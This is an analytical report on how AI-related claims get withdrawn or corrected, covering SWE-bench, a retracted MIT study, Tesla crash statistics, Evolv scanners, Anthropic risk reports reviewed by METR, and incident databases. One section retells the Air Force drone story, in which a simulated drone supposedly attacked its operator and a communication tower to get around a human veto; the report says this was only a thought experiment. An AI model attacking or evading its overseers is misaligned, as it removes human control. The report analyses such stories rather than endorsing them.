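OpenAI created Verified partly for safety reasons. In 2024, its Preparedness Framework had a risk category for models that can act on their own, and the ability to complete software tasks was a key part of the "Medium" level. SWE-bench was one of several tests OpenAI used to check whether models had reached that level.

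Unfair tests could have hidden a model's progress toward that level. Contamination can have the opposite effect, because a model that remembers the answers can seem better at independent work than it is. A developer might then add unnecessary safeguards.

Neither the February post nor the July post identifies a safety determination that OpenAI reopened or lists corrected scores for earlier models. The July post does acknowledge that faulty tests can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments a developer makes that a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI may have reviewed earlier decisions privately and found nothing to change.

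Most decisions would probably have stood. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that SWE-bench covered only a narrow part of the Medium level and needed other tests alongside it. If those tests clearly pointed to the same risk level, a better SWE-bench score wouldn't have mattered. Outsiders could check this only if OpenAI published how close each model was to the threshold and how much weight it gave each test.

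### Correction or ordinary turnover

Even if every developer had dropped Verified and Pro by December, ordinary turnover could have been the reason.

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release, and 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. Tests therefore often disappear after a single announcement, whether or not anyone has found a fault in them.

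This is a poor comparison for Verified, though, because it was the seventh most popular benchmark in the collection, and popular tests presumably last longer than obscure ones. A single year of data can't show how long popular tests last. The study also covers only announcements, so a score that a developer moved from its announcement to a system card would seem to have disappeared.

Artificial Analysis used SWE-bench Pro in its coding index for about a month, then replaced it with DeepSWE, which it used for about four months. It replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode in October and moved to a newer version of FrontierCode in November. Its notes on these changes don't mention a public withdrawal of DeepSWE, so an index can drop a test this quickly without one.

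The usual explanation for the move away from SWE-bench was that the tests had become too easy. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, a June 2026 article on DeepLearning.AI's website, reported that the SWE-bench family was "giving way" to harder tests. It mentioned contamination as a possible reason for the high scores, but mainly described the new tests as a response to more capable models.

Baack and colleagues also give an example in which criticism had no visible effect. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the test in model announcements came afterwards. If mentions had been spread evenly over the year, the last five months would have accounted for about 42%, so the test's use was growing.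 Developers didn't abandon it, though its use might have grown faster without the criticism.

The withdrawals most clearly affected people who build tests. Both repairs of Pro cite OpenAI's audit, and SWE-Bench Pro Verified used it to help find faulty tasks. For developers who only report scores, the evidence is compatible with no effect. A better study would compare SWE-bench Verified with equally popular tests that had similarly high scores but that nobody had withdrawn.

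### Delay in academic papers

Academic papers may keep using a withdrawn test simply because they take so long to publish. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured a related delay by comparing the language models that papers evaluated with the best one available at the time. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much newer Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

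The gap was only 3.52 points among the 746 papers that had a score on the index and gave the date of testing. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date for many of the others, which could account for part of the difference. Papers that report their dates may also be more careful in other ways.

A result on an older model is outdated rather than withdrawn, and the study didn't measure which benchmarks the papers used. But the same delay would apply to a withdrawn benchmark, so researchers who ran their experiments in January 2026 could publish Verified scores in the autumn without having ignored OpenAI's notice.

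*Frontier Lag* itself uses a SWE-bench Verified score, Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8%, in its September 2026 version. The score is the starting point for a worked example of how much lower a result could be if researchers used older models and fewer tools. Faults in the benchmark matter little there because the example is only an illustration.

Delay can't explain every use of the withdrawn tests. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) included both Verified and Pro among five "recent agentic coding benchmarks". The researchers tested models as new as GPT-5.6, so some of their work came after both withdrawals. They had a good reason to use faulty tests, because they were studying the faults. They wrote new tests for solutions that had already passed and found that 34.4% of those solutions, across the five benchmarks, broke a requirement of the task. Correcting for this lowered the overall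 success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

A reader often can't tell whether a paper's authors overlooked a withdrawal or finished their experiments before it. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they examined gave the date of the evaluation.

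## Withdrawn studies and safety claims about AI in policy and deployment

In March 2025, the US Congress's research service told lawmakers that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more new materials. Seven weeks later, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disowned the study behind this figure, and the service removed the finding from its paper, leaving a clearer record than exists for most withdrawn AI findings.

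### The materials laboratory study

The 44% figure came from *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student in economics at MIT. The paper described a company that had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, which led to 39% more patent filings. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

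The study was famous even though no journal had published it. Toner-Rodgers had posted it on arXiv, where researchers share papers before peer review, and submitted it to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*. *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post about the study's warning signs, reports that *The Wall Street Journal* covered it within days and quoted two leading MIT economists. Daron Acemoglu called it "fantastic", and David Autor said he was "floored".

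On March 27, 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* summarized three experiments for Congress. In two of them, AI helped less experienced workers most. In the third, by Toner-Rodgers, it most helped scientists who were already more productive. *Case Studies* also reported that the company in the third experiment had fired 3% of its scientists, and that those who were worse at judging ideas were the most likely to be fired.

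Five days later, the president of the European Central Bank told a conference that AI seemed to help high performers most in complex work, and that inequality among workers was therefore likely to rise (Lagarde, 2025, *The transformative power of AI*). Toner-Rodgers's study was one of three she cited for this.

MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) says that Acemoglu and Autor raised concerns about the study and that the university began a confidential review in early February. On May 16, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Outsiders therefore had no official warning for about three months, during which both Congress and the central bank's audience heard the study's result. A journal could have published an expression of concern, but MIT said that privacy law and its own policy prevented it from disclosing even the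 outcome of its review.

MIT understood that only a paper's authors could ask arXiv to withdraw it. It had told Toner-Rodgers to make the request, but he had not done so, and MIT asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn anyway. arXiv's administrators did this on May 20, four days after the public statement.

On May 25, the suggested citation for Toner-Rodgers's paper in IDEAS, an index of economics research, still described it as "revised May 2025". Anyone who copied that citation would have presented a withdrawn study as a newly revised one.

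The Congressional Research Service dated its corrected paper May 16, although the file is stamped May 20. It removed the study, labeled the paper version 2, and added a note naming the study and quoting the warning not to rely on it. These steps are close to those in the medical editors' guidance for journals.

In the March version, the three experiments disagreed about who benefits from AI, and the paper concluded that much was still unknown. The two experiments that remain after the correction agree that less experienced workers benefit most. The paper still says that much is unknown, which is reasonable with only two experiments, but that conclusion is no longer based on conflicting results. EveryCRSReport.com, an archive of the service's papers, still hosts the March version, and the file itself contains no warning.

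The text of Lagarde's speech had no correction note as of July 2026. Her point about high performers still has some support, because the other two studies she cited, on entrepreneurs and investors, don't depend on Toner-Rodgers's data. The bank may also regard a speech as a record of what the speaker said at the time, but a note beside the footnote would have preserved that record and warned readers.

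Neither document shows that the study changed a decision. The main weakness of Malkov and colleagues' broader count of retracted research in policy documents is likewise that it doesn't show whether the research changed decisions. Some people still believed the study's result after it was withdrawn. In the discussion below *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent*, a reader who knew about the withdrawal still found the result plausible. AI may well help scientists find materials, but this study is no longer evidence that it does.

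### ChatGPT in the classroom

Peer review didn't prevent a similar problem in education research. In May 2025, *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a Springer Nature journal, published a meta-analysis of 51 studies comparing students who used ChatGPT with those who didn't. According to Landymore's *A Major Paper Claiming AI Is Good for Students Just Got Retracted*, the meta-analysis reported a "large positive impact" on learning performance and recommended that teachers actively use ChatGPT.

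The journal retracted the paper on April 22, 2026, because of discrepancies in the analysis. The researchers had not replied to the journal's inquiries, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*.

Other researchers had objected much earlier. Soon after publication, Ilkka Tuomi, chief scientist at the company Meaning Processing, warned on LinkedIn that the paper seemed to combine incompatible studies of different kinds of students and teaching methods. Ben Williamson, who studies digital education at the University of Edinburgh, doubted that researchers could have completed dozens of good studies in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release. If they are right, correcting the discrepancies would not have made the paper sound, because its pooled number had no clear meaning.

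*Integrity Breach*, a blog post about the retraction, counts 504 citations, or about ten a week, 262 of them in Springer Nature's own journals. The retracted papers in Kühberger and colleagues' study averaged about five a *year* before retraction, although differences between fields and citation indexes account for some of this gap.

Many people seem to have relied on the paper's conclusion. Williamson said that social media users treated it as "gold standard evidence", and the University of Edinburgh's *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education* (2026) notes that people had "copiously cited" it in support of classroom chatbots. *Integrity Breach* reports an informal search for citing papers that anyone had flagged for re-examination, which found none. Springer Nature could check its own 262 citations thoroughly, as it did for papers that used the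 autism photos.

It is much harder to tell whether any school changed its approach. Landymore describes a heavy push to bring AI into education, including a requirement that all Ohio State University students take a course in using it. Computing reports that some governments are instead reintroducing printed textbooks because of worries about screen time and cheating. Neither article connects these decisions to the paper, so they aren't evidence that the paper or its retraction had any influence.

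### A missing paper on ransomware

In ransomware attacks, criminals lock an organization's files and demand payment. A 2025 working paper from a cybersecurity group at MIT's Sloan School of Management reported that AI was behind about 80% of the 2,800 attacks it examined. Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells cybersecurity products. MIT Sloan then promoted the figure in an article on its website.

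That autumn, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the paper attributed AI use to nearly every major ransomware gang without giving evidence. MIT Sloan took the paper down and left a message that the authors were updating it in response to recent reviews. It also revised its article.

Taking down the ransomware paper was more like removing a dataset than retracting a study. Somebody who had already put the 80% figure in a presentation could follow the link, find the paper gone, and reasonably expect a new version with a similar number. In May, MIT had told readers not to rely on Toner-Rodgers's study, but readers couldn't learn from the message about the ransomware paper whether the 80% figure was wrong.

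The error could also distort security spending. A company that believes AI drives four out of five attacks may buy specialized defenses before it fixes weak passwords and patches its software. The number of such purchases is unknown.

### Tesla's 40%

In January 2017, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system, which it had opened after a fatal crash. Its closing report compared crash rates before and after Tesla installed Autosteer, the feature that keeps a car in its lane. The rate had fallen by almost 40%, from 1.3 to 0.8 crashes per million miles.

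Tesla used this figure to defend its system after another driver died in California in March 2018, writing that the US government had found a reduction in crashes of as much as 40%. NHTSA then told reporters that it had not assessed how effective Autosteer was. The agency had compared cars with and without the software, whether or not it was in use when a crash happened.

Quality Control Systems, a statistics firm, sued to get the data and published a reanalysis in February 2019, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*. For most of the 43,781 cars, Tesla's data didn't show exactly how far the car had traveled before Autosteer was installed. NHTSA had left out miles that it couldn't identify as driven before or after installation.

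An invented example shows how this can produce a safety benefit from nothing. Suppose a group of cars travels 10 million miles before the installation and 10 million after it, with 10 crashes in each period. If 4 million of the earlier miles are missing but all the crashes still count, the rates are

before: 10 / 6 = 1.67 crashes per million miles

after: 10 / 10 = 1.00 crashes per million miles.

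The crash rate seems to fall by 40%, although nothing has changed.

Only 5,714 cars had exact mileage for the periods before and after Autosteer was installed. Among these, the crash rate rose by 59% after installation. The official figure therefore depended on how NHTSA handled the missing mileage. The 59% rise is poor evidence that Autosteer causes crashes, because these cars were 13% of the total and may have differed from the others.

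NHTSA said it would review the reanalysis. Tesla had started publishing its own quarterly crash figures the previous October, so it could quote those and had little need to defend or correct the old number. The original report was two years old by then, and anyone who bought a Tesla because of the 40% figure had probably done so some time before the reanalysis.

### Schools and weapons scanners

Evolv sells walk-through scanners that use AI to tell weapons from harmless metal objects. More than 800 US schools had them by November 2024, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of making false claims about them. According to the FTC, Evolv had advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons and let people through without stopping them for ordinary belongings. But the scanners had missed knives and guns, and had stopped students for carrying laptops and binders.

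The settlement banned Evolv from making unsupported claims about its scanners. It also let schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023, many of which lasted several years. Schools had 60 days to decide after receiving a notice from the company.

Unlike the other withdrawals here, this one came with direct notice to known users and a way to reverse their decision. The share of eligible schools that canceled would be a useful measure of how well this works, though some schools might have read the notice carefully and kept their scanners because they thought them better than having none.

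Cost can also keep a buyer who knows about the problem from replacing the product. In October 2022, a student in Utica, New York, got a knife past the Evolv scanners at a high school and stabbed another student. The BBC reported the following year that the school had replaced its scanners with metal detectors. The district kept using Evolv scanners in its other schools because it couldn't afford to replace them.

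### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain why it considers its models safe enough to use. In its February 2026 report, it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed this argument and concluded in May that the report didn't adequately support it (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to amend the public version of the report, and published both its original review and an updated one so that readers could see what had changed.

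In August, Anthropic itself revised a different part of the February report. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the company found its bioweapon filters had not covered 133 million exchanges with contractors. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a blogger's analysis, the gap lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it, and the company retroactively changed its verdict on the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The new verdict was still no worse than "low". The retroactive change makes the original verdict a withdrawn finding, not just an outdated one.

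The August report also addressed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, for which the company's safety policy sets an early warning threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase.

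Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the speed-up below two. METR saw a private version, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two:

| Source | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Public report, August | "Not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private version | Central estimate just below 2, but possibly above it |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| METR's separate estimate, November | About 2 |

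The last row uses Anthropic's rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025 as its baseline. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August claim as a comparison with how fast research would go without AI, so the two numbers don't measure exactly the same thing.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. It also judged that the public report had understated the acceleration by describing the speed-up as less than twofold, when "roughly twofold" would have been more informative.

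The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range for the November estimate as about 1.3 to 3. "Less than two" sounds more definite than that range, and it covers only half of the threshold, which also includes what the company expects. If progress is at 1.97 times the old rate and still accelerating, a company could expect to pass 2 very soon.

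Outsiders can't settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) also simplified the result. It reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks.

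Anthropic changed its own position the same month. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported on November 3 that the company had added text about AI safety to the filing for its stock market launch. Cotra quotes Anthropic as writing in that week's filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In another amendment on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

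These dates don't show whether METR's review influenced the decision. The first change came before METR published, but Anthropic had the right to redact METR's text and so could have known its findings earlier. The company could also have reached the same conclusion from its own data. The new determination didn't withdraw the August report either, since a forecast made in November can differ from one made in the summer without either being a mistake.

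### Which cases become known

All these cases attracted attention from journalists, regulators or well-known critics. Such cases are the easiest to find and probably the most likely to end in a correction, so they are a poor guide to how often people correct false claims about AI.

Suppose there are 100 false claims, of which 10 are famous and 90 are obscure. Somebody corrects 9 of the famous ones and 9 of the obscure ones. A researcher looking for case histories will find all 10 famous claims, along with the 9 obscure ones that have a public correction:

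| | Claims | Corrected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All false claims | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| Claims the researcher finds | 19 | 18 | 95% |

The researcher would conclude that nearly every false claim gets corrected, when more than four out of five don't.

Very public releases can also get corrected faster. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on unsolved mathematics problems in October 2026 and withdrew three of them in less than a day because of errors. Thousands of mathematicians had a reason to check that work, far more people than have a reason to check a school district's slide about scanners.

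Journals sometimes correct obscure studies. Retraction Watch's *CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026) describes a survey on AI and people's confidence in their work. A psychology journal published the study in April and had retracted it by mid-September. Its only author had refused to share the data with the editors. Even this case is publicly known only because the journal acted and a specialist website reported it.

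Selecting these cases can also exaggerate the harm. A paper with 504 citations has far more chances to mislead people than a typical one, so the average false claim probably does less damage than these did, even if nobody corrects it. A better study would start with every AI claim that a set of policy papers or purchasing documents relied on in a given year, before anyone knew which would fail, and follow them all.

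## AI incident reports that were later revised

The first public account of an AI incident usually comes from witnesses, police, reporters or the company involved, before anyone has examined the system's logs. Witnesses and police often see only the aftermath. The company knows more but has a reason to defend its product. Entries in incident databases are based on these early accounts and can stay the same after investigators reach a different conclusion.

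### The Tesla with nobody in the driver's seat

On April 17, 2021, a Tesla Model S ran off a residential road in Spring, Texas, hit a tree and caught fire, killing both people inside. One body was in the front passenger seat and the other in the back. According to Fortune's *In fatal Tesla crash, ‘no one’ was driving, investigators say* (2021), the local constable, Mark Herman, said the position of the bodies made authorities certain that nobody had been driving. A relative also said the owner had jumped into the back seat at the start of the drive, according to Electrek's *Tesla is cleared in highly publicized fatal crash*.

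Many news reports blamed Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which combines cruise control with automatic steering, for the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary report in May 2021, an update that October, and its final report, *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire*, in February 2023.

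| Date | Source | Account |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Constable | Nobody was driving |
| April 19, 2021 | Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive | Autopilot was not on |
| May 10, 2021 | NTSB, preliminary | Home video shows the owner getting into the driver's seat |
| October 21, 2021 | NTSB, update | Somebody was in the driver's seat when the car crashed |
| February 8, 2023 | NTSB, final | The driver was speeding and impaired by alcohol and sedating antihistamines |

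Herman wrongly inferred from the empty driver's seat after the crash that no one had been sitting there before it. The NTSB concluded that the driver had probably moved to the back seat after the impact, according to Fortune's *Deadly Texas Tesla crash mystery solved* (2023). The fire had destroyed the car's onboard storage, so investigators relied on other evidence, including the bent steering wheel and a damaged module that had recorded the car's speed.

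The NTSB also tested a similar car on the same road. Autopilot wouldn't turn on because the road had no lane markings. Cruise control worked, but only up to about 30 miles per hour, and the car that crashed had reached 67. That car had also accelerated harder than cruise control would have, so the NTSB concluded that cruise control was off too. Musk was right that Autopilot was off, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

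Politicians responded before the NTSB had published anything, but they were fairly careful. In a letter released five days after the crash, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Edward Markey called the police account preliminary, mentioned Musk's denial, and asked NHTSA, the road safety regulator, for a full investigation and recommendations (Office of U.S. Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2021). Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg said the same day that investigators were still gathering information, according to Taiwan News. Both responses would have been reasonable even if everyone had known that a man was driving.

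The two senators brought up the "deadly Texas crash" again in June 2022, in *Blumenthal & Markey Call for Swift NHTSA Investigative & Enforcement Action*. They didn't mention the NTSB's update from eight months earlier, but they didn't repeat the police account either. They wanted tougher enforcement mainly because of new data on more than 500 other crashes.

### How people describe the crash now

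The AI Incident Database still attributes the crash to an AI system. Its entry, *Incident 337*, is titled "Tesla Model S on ACC Crashed into Tree in Texas, Killing Two People". The NTSB found that adaptive cruise control (ACC) was off. The entry's Japanese version, *インシデント 337*, still had an equivalent title in December 2026, nearly four years after the final report. All nine attached news reports are from 2021.

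In April 2026, the database's automatic classifier had listed the entry's risk as "overreliance and unsafe use". By December, a second automatic classification had added "lack of capability or robustness", and according to the page, no person had corrected it. Neither category fits a crash in which the AI system was off. Anyone who counts incidents by category would now count this error under two headings instead of one.

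News articles handled the correction better, but not perfectly. CBS News' *NTSB solves mystery of deadly Tesla crash* explained that the driver had moved after the impact, but its headline still described the crash as having "no one behind the wheel". The Truth About Cars' *These Fatal Tesla Autopilot Crashes Can Tell Us a Lot* also reported that the driver had been in front, but still listed the crash as an Autopilot crash. Both this article and Fortune's 2023 article said he could have used cruise control, without making clear that the NTSB had ruled this out.

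### Two corrections from the original source

In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a simulated test of an AI-controlled drone. The drone was supposed to destroy missile sites, but a human made the final decision. According to PolitiFact, Hamilton said the drone attacked its operator when the operator refused permission, because its training had reinforced destroying the sites. He said that after it was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the operator's communication tower.

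On June 2, the society added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*.

The War Zone, a military news site, added the correction to its article, but below a paragraph that retold the original story. PolitiFact was still checking Instagram posts about the simulation three days after the correction. Some of those posts may have been older than the correction, so they don't show that people ignored it. The story can still illustrate how a badly designed reward might go wrong, but it isn't evidence that a drone has ever behaved this way, even in a simulation.

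The second case is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on November 13, 2025. Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations, and that AI had done 80–90% of the work. The post originally gave the attack's peak speed as "thousands of requests per second". A day later, Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and explained the change in a note at the bottom.

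Although the wording is similar, an attacker would make 7.2 million requests an hour at 2,000 a second, but only 7,200 at two a second.

Fortune (2025) used the corrected wording on November 14, but The AI Track's *Anthropic Reports Cyber-Espionage Campaign by Chinese State Group* still gave the speed as thousands of requests per second in June 2026. One website isn't enough to tell how often the uncorrected figure stays in use.

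The mistake about request speed probably matters less than a separate dispute about how much of the attack was autonomous. The AI Incident Database attached Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) to its entry on the campaign, so readers can find the objection. The corrected speed is weak evidence of what the AI did on its own, because ordinary software can also send several requests a second.

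### Disputed, merged and disproved entries

Editors of the AI Incident Database don't try to determine which allegations are true. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them to use words such as "reportedly" and to add a later correction to the existing entry as another report. They can also choose to explain a later development in a note. If two entries turn out to describe the same event, editors merge them, and the retired entry's number redirects to the remaining entry.

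These rules work well for duplicates and ongoing disputes, but less well when an investigation disproves the original allegation, because somebody has to notice the new finding and submit it. The description of the Spring crash contains the word "reportedly", so it follows the rule on cautious language but still misleads readers. The incident's page shows the date, the number of reports and the editor, but no status such as "disputed".

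The crash may not belong in the database. Under the database's guide, an incident doesn't qualify if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, which is the case here if the NTSB is right that the system was off.

A more recent Texas crash shows how much an entry's wording can help. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla drove into a house in Katy and killed a woman inside. The driver said a driver-assistance system had been on. The database's entry, *Incident 1552*, attributed that claim to him in its title, and its description added a Tesla executive's claim that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

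The NTSB's preliminary finding, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (July 15, 2026), supported parts of both accounts. The driver had turned on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more advanced system than Autopilot, and then overridden it with the accelerator. The entry needed little correction because its editor hadn't chosen between the accounts.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. In late November 2026, the OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Kills Woman in Texas Home* (2026) still described the death as "directly linked to the vehicle operating under Autopilot". It did not mention the accelerator or the NTSB's finding from four months earlier.

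A second entry, OECD's *Tesla AI-Driven Vehicle Crashes Spark Safety Concerns in the US* (2026), covers two fatal crashes, one in Texas and one in California. The Texas crash seems to be the same Katy crash. If so, anyone adding up the monitor's entries would count it twice.

### Whether the counts change

Atherton and McGregor warn that the number of incidents linked to a company in the live AI Incident Database may change after editors clean up old entries, while a downloaded copy stays the same. A researcher who published a count from an old download would have to repeat the analysis with current data to find out whether it still held.

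The total also depends on whether the researcher counts incidents or reports. In 2024, the database had more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports about them, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Counting reports would therefore give a total about four times as high.

Revisions can create a false trend. Suppose 80 real incidents happen every year, but editors initially record 100 because 20 entries are duplicates or mistakes. They remove those 20 over the following year. A chart made at the end of the second year would compare 80 cleaned entries with 100 new ones and show a 25% increase, although the number of real incidents had not changed. Editors also add old incidents they first missed, which has the opposite effect on the trend.

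There is very little evidence about how often this happens, so the oversight in the Spring entry could be unusual or typical. Several of the known cases involve the same carmaker, and nobody seems to have compared a random sample of database entries with the findings of later investigations.

### Lessons from aviation and software security

Aviation investigators tell readers from the start that their first account may change. The international rules, known as Annex 13, call for a preliminary report within 30 days of an accident and a final report within a year if possible. If the final report takes longer, investigators are supposed to publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

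The NTSB takes a similar approach to road crashes. It published its preliminary report on the Spring crash after 23 days and warned readers not to draw conclusions about the cause. The final report took almost 22 months. A database editor who sees the word "preliminary" knows to look for another report, but wouldn't know from a constable's television interview that one was coming.

In software security, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which partly inspired the AI Incident Database, gives each publicly known flaw a number. If somebody contests whether a flaw is a vulnerability, its record can stay published with a "disputed" tag. The program marks a record "rejected" if nobody should use it any longer, perhaps because it duplicates another or was a mistake. The number stays in the catalog with the reason, so people who have cited it can find out what happened.

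An editor using the same labels could have marked the Spring entry "disputed" when Musk contradicted the police and "rejected" as an AI incident after the final report. Software that counts incidents could then leave the entry out. Changing the label would take the editor much less work than rewriting the entry.

### Reports due within days

Developers of the most advanced AI models now have legal deadlines for reporting serious incidents. California requires them to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. From January 1, 2027, New York will require a report within 72 hours. Neither law is about car crashes, but the Spring case shows how little people may know when a report is due. Both deadlines would have passed before the NTSB published the evidence that the owner had got into the driver's seat.

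Even with access to its own logs, a developer needs time to investigate an incident. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the espionage campaign. If a 72-hour reporting deadline had run from detection, it would have had to file with about a week of that work left. Its public report came out roughly two months after detection and still contained an error.

Early filings are therefore likely to be provisional. California's law allows developers to amend a report if they learn more after filing, but doesn't require them to. The bill that New York legislators passed in 2025 didn't require updates either. Later amendments brought it closer to California's law, so updates are probably still voluntary.

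Under a voluntary system, developers have good reason to correct a filing that made them look worse than they deserved, but much less reason to correct one that made them look better. Outsiders may have trouble spotting the errors that remain. California's emergency services office is due to publish yearly summaries from 2027, but these will combine incidents and omit identifying details. An uncorrected filing could therefore affect the totals without anyone outside the government being able to identify it.

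### When the company's account is wrong

A company's first denial can also be wrong, so a case like Spring is not a reason to believe whatever the company's data shows. In 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot crashed in Key Largo, Florida, killing a young woman and severely injuring her boyfriend. Tesla contested the resulting lawsuit, and a jury held it 33% responsible. The verdict included $200 million in punitive damages, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026).

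The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Failure and Data Suppression Lead to Fatal Crash* (2026) adds that evidence showed Tesla had withheld critical crash data. That summary is AI-generated, so it is weaker evidence than the verdict. If it is right, investigators who waited for the company's data would have been waiting for data that Tesla was withholding.

The Key Largo driver, like the Katy driver, had his foot on the accelerator, but the jury still assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility. The NTSB's finding about the accelerator in Katy therefore doesn't by itself clear Tesla. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* reported that accelerating had "disabled" the system, which goes further than the NTSB's statement that the driver overrode it. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so if the Katy entry were rewritten now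 to blame only the driver, it might need another correction.

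## Which correction mechanisms have worked

In a trial with almost 16,000 retracted papers, emailing people who had cited them did not measurably reduce citations to the papers.

The trial tested RetractoBot, a program that tells authors when a paper they have cited has been retracted. (RetractionBot is a separate program that flags references on Wikipedia.) DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, randomly assigned 7,958 retracted papers to an email group and 7,963 to a control group. In January and February 2024, they sent 246,749 deliverable emails to authors who had cited papers in the email group. They waited three months, so that articles already in press could come out, and then counted new citations for a year. This count was the main outcome announced in the Bennett Institute's *RetractoBot* plan. The results seem to be public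 only as a conference abstract.

The difference in citation rates between the two groups was −0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.055 to 0.041. The abstract doesn't give the unit. If it is the logarithmic scale that such models normally use, the true effect is probably between a 5% fall in citations and a 4% rise. If it is citations per paper per year, the largest plausible fall is about 55 citations a year per 1,000 papers, or roughly 3% at the citation rate in Kühberger and colleagues' data. A large reduction is very unlikely in either case.

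Of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question in the email, 80.6% had not known about any of the retractions it listed. Only about six answers came back for every 100 emails, though, and people who already knew may have been less likely to reply.

One likely reason for the null result is that most future citations come from people who have never cited the paper, and they got no email. Suppose a retracted paper would receive 100 more citations, 10 of them from authors who had already cited it. If the email stopped half of those 10, the total would fall by only 5%, a drop that could easily go undetected in the trial. So RetractoBot may have changed its recipients' behavior without much effect on the paper's total citations.

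The follow-up may also have started too early. Medical journals take a median of 224 days to publish a submitted article, so articles submitted just after the last email would typically have appeared in mid-September 2024, more than four months into the count. DeVito and colleagues plan to check whether an effect emerges later.

### Asking authors to correct their own work

A second trial, by Avenell, Bolland and colleagues, asked recipients to do more than avoid a citation. *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines* found 88 reviews and guidelines that had used 27 retracted trials from one research group, apparently Sato's, without acknowledging the retractions. The researchers judged that the findings of 45 would probably change without those trials, 39 of them substantially.

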